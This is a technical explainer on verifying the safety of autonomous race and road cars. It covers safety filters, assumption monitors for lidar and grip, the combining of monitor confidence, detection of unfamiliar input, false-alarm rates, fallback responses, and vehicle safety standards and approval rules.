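Stopping can create a new danger. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) discusses "passive safety", which requires only that the car is standing still if a collision happens. This limits the harm the car itself does, and on a city street it may settle who was to blame. On a racing line it offers little protection, as the reported sensor failure and hard stop at Imola suggest. An emergency path could instead lead the car off the racing line before it stops, but the planner would have to check that the run-off area is clear and that the car behind isn't heading there too.

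Even a perfect filter can't prevent a crash once the car is in an inevitable collision state, where every available command leads to a collision. An opponent swerving across the car's path can create such a state. A longer prediction horizon makes these states rarer but, as in RSS, only assumptions about other drivers can rule them out.

### Whether filters make a car too slow to race

Racing teams have good reason to worry that a cautious filter will make them lose. In the Simplex tests, the check labelled 80% to 98% of the camera network's commands safe at 0.5 m/s, depending on the set-up, but only 19% to 38% at 1.5 m/s. After every rejected command, a fallback drives the car at walking pace or slower for at least 1.5 s.

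Uncertainty about the car makes this worse. Musau and colleagues varied the constants that describe the motor and acceleration and recorded how much of the time the camera network controlled the car.

| Uncertainty in the constants | Network in charge, exact position known | Network in charge, position estimated by the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 15% | 76% | 65% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
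| 45% | 38% | 2% |

An uncertainty of 15% in these constants had a fairly small effect, but at 45% a car that estimated its own position hardly used its main controller. The constants don't include grip, so the figures don't transfer directly to a race track where grip varies by 50%. They do suggest that a filter made to tolerate such a range everywhere would rarely let the car race.

Bogomolov and colleagues' car was also about 35% slower than pure pursuit in the two-car test. This is weaker evidence against safety checks, because the older corridor method was just as slow, and the group says the cause was that its controller chose speeds poorly in corners.

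Hunter and Enyioha's filter, however, added only 0.5% to the lap time. The comparison favours the filter, since it could change the steering but could not brake directly. The planner in TUM's winning car at the 2024 A2RL final may be a better example. It isn't a verified safety filter, but it checks every candidate path and discards any that break its limits.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that a filter doesn't have to slow the car. A car on a perfect lap stays on the track, so it never enters a state from which leaving the track is unavoidable. A filter built with the exact limits would therefore not need to intervene on that lap. The lost time comes from the margins that engineers add because they don't know the limits exactly. In the earlier example of a straight, halving the assumed braking reduced the car's speed by 29%, but assuming 10% less braking than the car really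 has would reduce it by only about 5%. A team can therefore gain more speed by measuring grip well than by removing the filter's last few metres of margin.

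## Keeping a guarantee valid on the track and the road

A proof rests on assumptions about sensors, delays, opponents and software as well as grip, and it no longer applies to the car if any of them is false. Ruchkin's *CAREER* describes a project that treats "assumption engineering" as a separate job, which involves finding the assumptions and writing them down, testing them before and during operation, and recovering when one fails. Small-scale racing will be one of its test cases. The project runs from June 2025 to May 2030, so most of its results are still to come.

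### Listing and testing the assumptions

Published proofs often leave assumptions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers and sorted them into 14 types. Modelling assumptions made up 54% of the labels, while sensing and perception made up only 8.5%. Even papers that used a neural network rarely stated any assumptions about it.

An assumption is useful only if someone could detect that it is false. "The lidar is reliable" is too vague to test, but a simple counter can check whether "at most 2 of any 10 consecutive scans are missing". One of the surveyed proofs relies on a limit of this form. The table gives examples of testable assumptions for a race car.

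| Assumption | Check before the run | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts inside the proved range | Measure its position and heading | Engage the verified controller only inside that range |
| The brakes deliver at least b | Brake tests on the day's surface and tyres | Estimate friction and look for wheel slip |
| Sensor errors stay within a bound | Measure known distances, including to shiny surfaces | Count missing readings and compare sensors |
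| Commands arrive within 0.1 s | Run all the software under its heaviest load | Time-stamp every reading and command |
| Opponents brake no harder than a stated limit | Study recorded races and agree rules | Estimate the leading car's deceleration |
| The network is the one in the proof | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | Block updates |

A brake test is an easy way to check the deceleration that a proof assumes. A car that stops from 20 m/s in 27 m has braked at an average of 20²/(2 × 27) = 7.4 m/s², so a proof that assumes it can brake at 8 m/s² doesn't apply. But each test covers only one stretch of track at one tyre temperature.

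Measuring grip while driving is harder, because gentle driving reveals little about it. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² without sliding shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.3. In 2025, TEA Lab announced a method that detects slip and estimates friction on one-tenth-scale cars using only lidar and a motion sensor. The lab itself called the method "pretty accurate".

Some run-time checks come too late to help. If the leading car brakes harder than the proof assumes, the following car can detect this only after the braking has begun. Such assumptions need a generous limit from the start.

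### Checking lidar readings against the model

For the sensor assumption, a monitor has to decide whether the readings could have come from the model in the proof. Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *ModelGuard*, turned this into a search. For the F1/10 car, let G(x) be the 21 lidar distances that a neural network model predicts for position and heading x, and let y be the measured distances, all scaled to between −1 and 1. A scan is consistent with the model if some x satisfies

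max |Gᵢ(x) − yᵢ| ≤ ε

where the maximum is over the rays i and ε is the permitted error. The program tries random values of x, and a single match settles the question. A miss also provides information, because G has a known Lipschitz constant L. If the largest error at x is E, no match can exist within a distance of (E − ε)/L.

Proving that no match exists can take a long time. With the study's values of L = 64 and ε = 0.195, a guess that misses by 0.5 rules out only positions within about 5 mm and headings within 0.3° of the guess. The modelled space is 1.5 m by 9.9 m with 180° of possible headings, so covering it would take about 54 million such guesses. At about 10.6 microseconds each, they would take over nine minutes, even if the regions they rule out never overlap.

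However, finding a match took less than half a second, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a scan as suspect if no match is found quickly. Of 88 recordings from the physical car, 55 matched the model. The comparison ignored the four largest errors in each scan because rays often went missing, so it would not detect a fault confined to four rays.

The group also considered an alarm that sounds when more than two-thirds of the scans from the last second are inconsistent. When the group applied it afterwards to four recorded runs, two of which ended in a crash, it would have given a warning 3 s before a crash. The threshold was hypothetical, and four runs are too few to show how often such an alarm would miss a crash or sound needlessly.

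A match can occur even when something is wrong. Two similar corridors can produce the same scan, and the F1/10 test checked sensor readings but not motion, so it couldn't detect a slippery floor, which requires a separate monitor.

### Combining several monitors

With several monitors running, the car still needs one decision about whether to trust the proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose three steps:

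1. Verify the system and write down which combination of assumptions is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and calibrate it so that assumptions given 80% hold about 80% of the time.
3. Combine the probabilities in a way that matches the logic of the proof.

If a proof needs two independent assumptions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both hold is their product, 0.72. Averaging is riskier because the result can be fairly high even when one assumption has probably failed. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2, the average is 0.58, while the product is 0.19.

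The calculation is different for backups. If either of two sensors is enough and each works with probability 0.9, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, provided they fail independently. If they always fail together, for example because rain blinds both, the probability is only 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues assume conditional independence and warn about assumptions that share a cause of failure.

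They also prove that the combined monitor's average error in predicting safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first term, e₁, is an upper bound on the chance that a run the model can't produce is still safe. The second, e₂, is an upper bound on the chance that a run is safe when the model can produce it but it breaks an assumption. The third, e₃, is the monitor's own error in judging the assumptions. With values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the predicted probability of safety could be off by up to 25 percentage points on average. The bound is therefore useful only when a broken assumption usually leads to failure.

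The group tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. They scored each monitor by the chance that it gives a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one; guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the combined monitor scored 0.82. These gains are modest, and the error bounds for specific combination rules cover only two monitors, fewer than a race car would need.

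### Detecting unfamiliar input

An end-to-end controller may have no explicit sensor model to check, but engineers can instead look for input that differs from the training data. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) introduced an influential early test, CARNOVEL, built in the CARLA simulator. Controllers trained in one simulated town had to drive on hills, roundabouts and unusually angled turns.

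The group trained several networks to score how likely an expert would be to follow a given path. If the networks' scores differ widely, the scene is probably unfamiliar. The car then chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three networks give path A scores of 9, 8 and 1, and path B scores of 6, 6 and 5. Path A has the higher average, but under this cautious rule the car chooses B because its lowest score is 5, compared with 1 for A.

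This rule raised the success rate from 74% to 87% on unusual turns, from 70% to 88% on hills and from 20% to 42% on roundabouts, compared with a similar method that used one network. Filos and colleagues also examined 50 crash scenes for each method and found that disagreement between networks was a useful warning sign four seconds before the crash, while the single network's own score was not. Another version worked like DAgger but queried the expert only when disagreement was high. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, and a driverless race car has no such expert on board.

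More recently, *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a DonkeyCar, a small camera-guided model car, on an indoor track about 20 m long. One detector scores how well an autoencoder rebuilds each image. The autoencoder learned from normal driving, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Another detector scores how unusual the motion and steering patterns are. The table shows the chance that each score ranks a faulty case above a normal one.

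| Score | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed commands | Delayed or frozen images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety network's own confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Image rebuilding error | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Motion and steering score | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rebuilding and motion combined | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The safety network's confidence was barely better than guessing. The image detector also picked up faults in the commands and timing. Mao and colleagues explain that such faults push the car off its usual path, where the camera records unfamiliar views. The warning may therefore come only after the car has started to go wrong. The scores measure how well the detector separates faulty from normal driving, not how many seconds of warning it gives.

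The group also used the detector to correct overconfident predictions of safety, where "safe" meant staying close enough to the centre line. Their program divides the log-odds of a prediction by a number T that grows with the detector's score. For example, a prediction of 98% has log-odds of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. With T = 3, this becomes 1.30, or 79%. Across the four faults, the average gap between predicted and actual safety fell to 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. The correction only pulls predictions towards 50%, so it can't turn a confident "safe" into a confident "unsafe".

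Unfamiliar input is an unreliable sign of danger. A new advertising banner might trigger an alarm although the track is clear, while a wall with a picture of a road on it might not. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a check based on reconstruction error can miss familiar-looking objects in the wrong place, and suggest adding a model that interprets the scene.

### How false alarms add up

A detector that runs 10 checks a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal checks produces a false alarm about every 10 seconds on average. A two-minute lap has 1,200 checks and therefore about 12 false alarms. If the checks are independent, the chance of a lap without one is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. To average one false alarm an hour, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 in 36,000 checks.

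A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed faults. If normal and faulty scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ranking score of 0.83, like the one above, would catch only about 16% of faulty images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Another option is to raise the alarm only after at least 7 flags in the last 10 checks. If errors are independent, false alarms almost disappear, and a detector that catches 80% of faulty images still raises the alarm in 88% of faulty one-second windows. But this takes about 0.7 s, during which a car at 70 m/s travels 49 m.

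Real errors tend to come in groups, because the same shadow appears in many consecutive images. If the 1% of flagged checks came in one-second bursts, a false alarm would still occur about every 100 seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure false alarms over whole laps, in varied light and weather, instead of multiplying the rate for single images.

When faults are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 80% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of fault-free checks. Out of 100,000 checks, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. If every alarm causes an emergency stop, the monitor may create more danger than it removes.

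### What the car should do after an alarm

The car's response should depend on which assumption has failed. If grip has fallen but the sensors work, the car can slow down until the braking rule holds again. If the proof allows 20 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.7, a drop to 0.5 reduces the safe speed to 20 × √(0.5/0.7), or about 17 m/s, for the same stopping distance. If an opponent behaves unexpectedly, the car can leave a larger gap. If the camera fails, the car needs a fallback that doesn't use it.

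The fallback must be safe under the conditions that triggered the alarm. If rain triggered it, a stopping manoeuvre proved safe only on dry tarmac is not enough.

The warning must also come early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 2.5 s, so a 3 s warning leaves half a second to spare. A car travelling at 70 m/s and braking at 20 m/s² needs 3.5 s, so the same warning is too short. The car could therefore slow down at a weak alarm and stop only if the alarm is stronger or lasts longer. This also makes false alarms less disruptive.

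Mao and colleagues left the response to future work. They mention earlier research on repairing corrupted images before the controller receives them, but warn that the repair could add something the camera never recorded. A repaired image might keep the car moving for a few seconds, but it is weak grounds for continuing at racing speed.

### What standards and approval rules require

On public roads, a developer also has to convince other people that the car is safe. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is built around a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. A formal proof can support one claim in that argument, such as "the car keeps a safe gap if its brakes deliver at least b". The developer then needs separate evidence that the brakes deliver at least b. UL 4600 also requires measurements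 that show whether claims remain true once the vehicle is in use, and assumption monitors provide something close to this.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the reflections in the corridor misled the F1/10 car's lidar even though the sensor worked as designed, because its design was inadequate for that setting. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such problems, including conditions nobody has yet identified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and monitoring in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

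Approval rules have legal force in the places that apply them. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. As first adopted, it required the system to avoid a slower car that cuts in, provided that the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in m/s. For v = 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 s, or a gap of 12 m. The formula allows 0.35 s before braking takes effect and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². It also requires that the other car keep its speed and that its sideways movement be visible for at least 0.72 s. An engineer could try to prove this property, but authorities assess it through tests and an audit of the manufacturer's documents.

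EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as driving passengers within a defined area. It combines document checks, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting after approval. The EU's AI Act leaves most detailed requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle law. The UN's vehicle forum planned a June 2026 vote on broader rules for automated driving, which would rely on safety cases, audits, tests and monitoring in use. Applicants need to check which version of the rules applies in their market on the date of approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale.

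None of these standards or rules requires a formal proof of a neural network. A proof can still strengthen an application, but it can't replace tests, an audit or evidence about the assumptions.

### What transfers from racing to roads

Verification methods transfer from race cars to road cars better than the specific numbers do. A road-car developer can use the same list of assumptions, timing checks and braking equations, and racing experience helps show how controllers behave near the limits of grip. But the developer can't assume that a family car in the rain will brake at a rate measured on warm slick tyres, or that a child running into the road will stay within limits taken from racing rules.

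Responses to alarms also transfer poorly from the track to the road. Race officials can stop a session and clear the track, while a robotaxi on a motorway has to deal with traffic that nobody controls. Regulation 157 therefore sets a target of braking at no more than 4 m/s² when the system stops the car because the driver hasn't taken over. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes 9 s and 163 m, and the car must still be able to steer and detect obstacles throughout.

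### How to judge a claimed guarantee

The table lists eight questions for assessing a guarantee, with answers for the F1/10 proof by Ivanov and colleagues, using the controllers that received 21 lidar rays.

| Question | Answer for the F1/10 claim |
|---|---|
| Which property? | The car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls |
| Which starting states? | A 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor |
| What time span? | 7 s, including one right turn |
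| Which vehicle model? | A kinematic bicycle at constant throttle, without tyre slip |
| Which disturbances? | The lidar model excludes misleading reflections |
| Which network version? | Seven of twelve trained networks passed, each with its own proof |
| Which physical tests? | 64 of 70 runs avoided the walls with most reflective surfaces covered, and 47 of 70 with them uncovered |
| What happens when an assumption fails? | The proof includes no monitor or fallback |

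These answers support a precise claim about seven networks in a modelled corridor, but they don't justify letting the car drive unattended in a real corridor, because the lidar assumption failed there and the car had no planned response.

The missing response may be fairly easy to add. If the car braked at 3 m/s², it could stop from its top speed of about 2.4 m/s in 0.8 s, so the 3 s warning in Carpenter and colleagues' example would be long enough. The team would first have to measure the braking rate on that floor and test the alarm on many new runs with its threshold fixed in advance.
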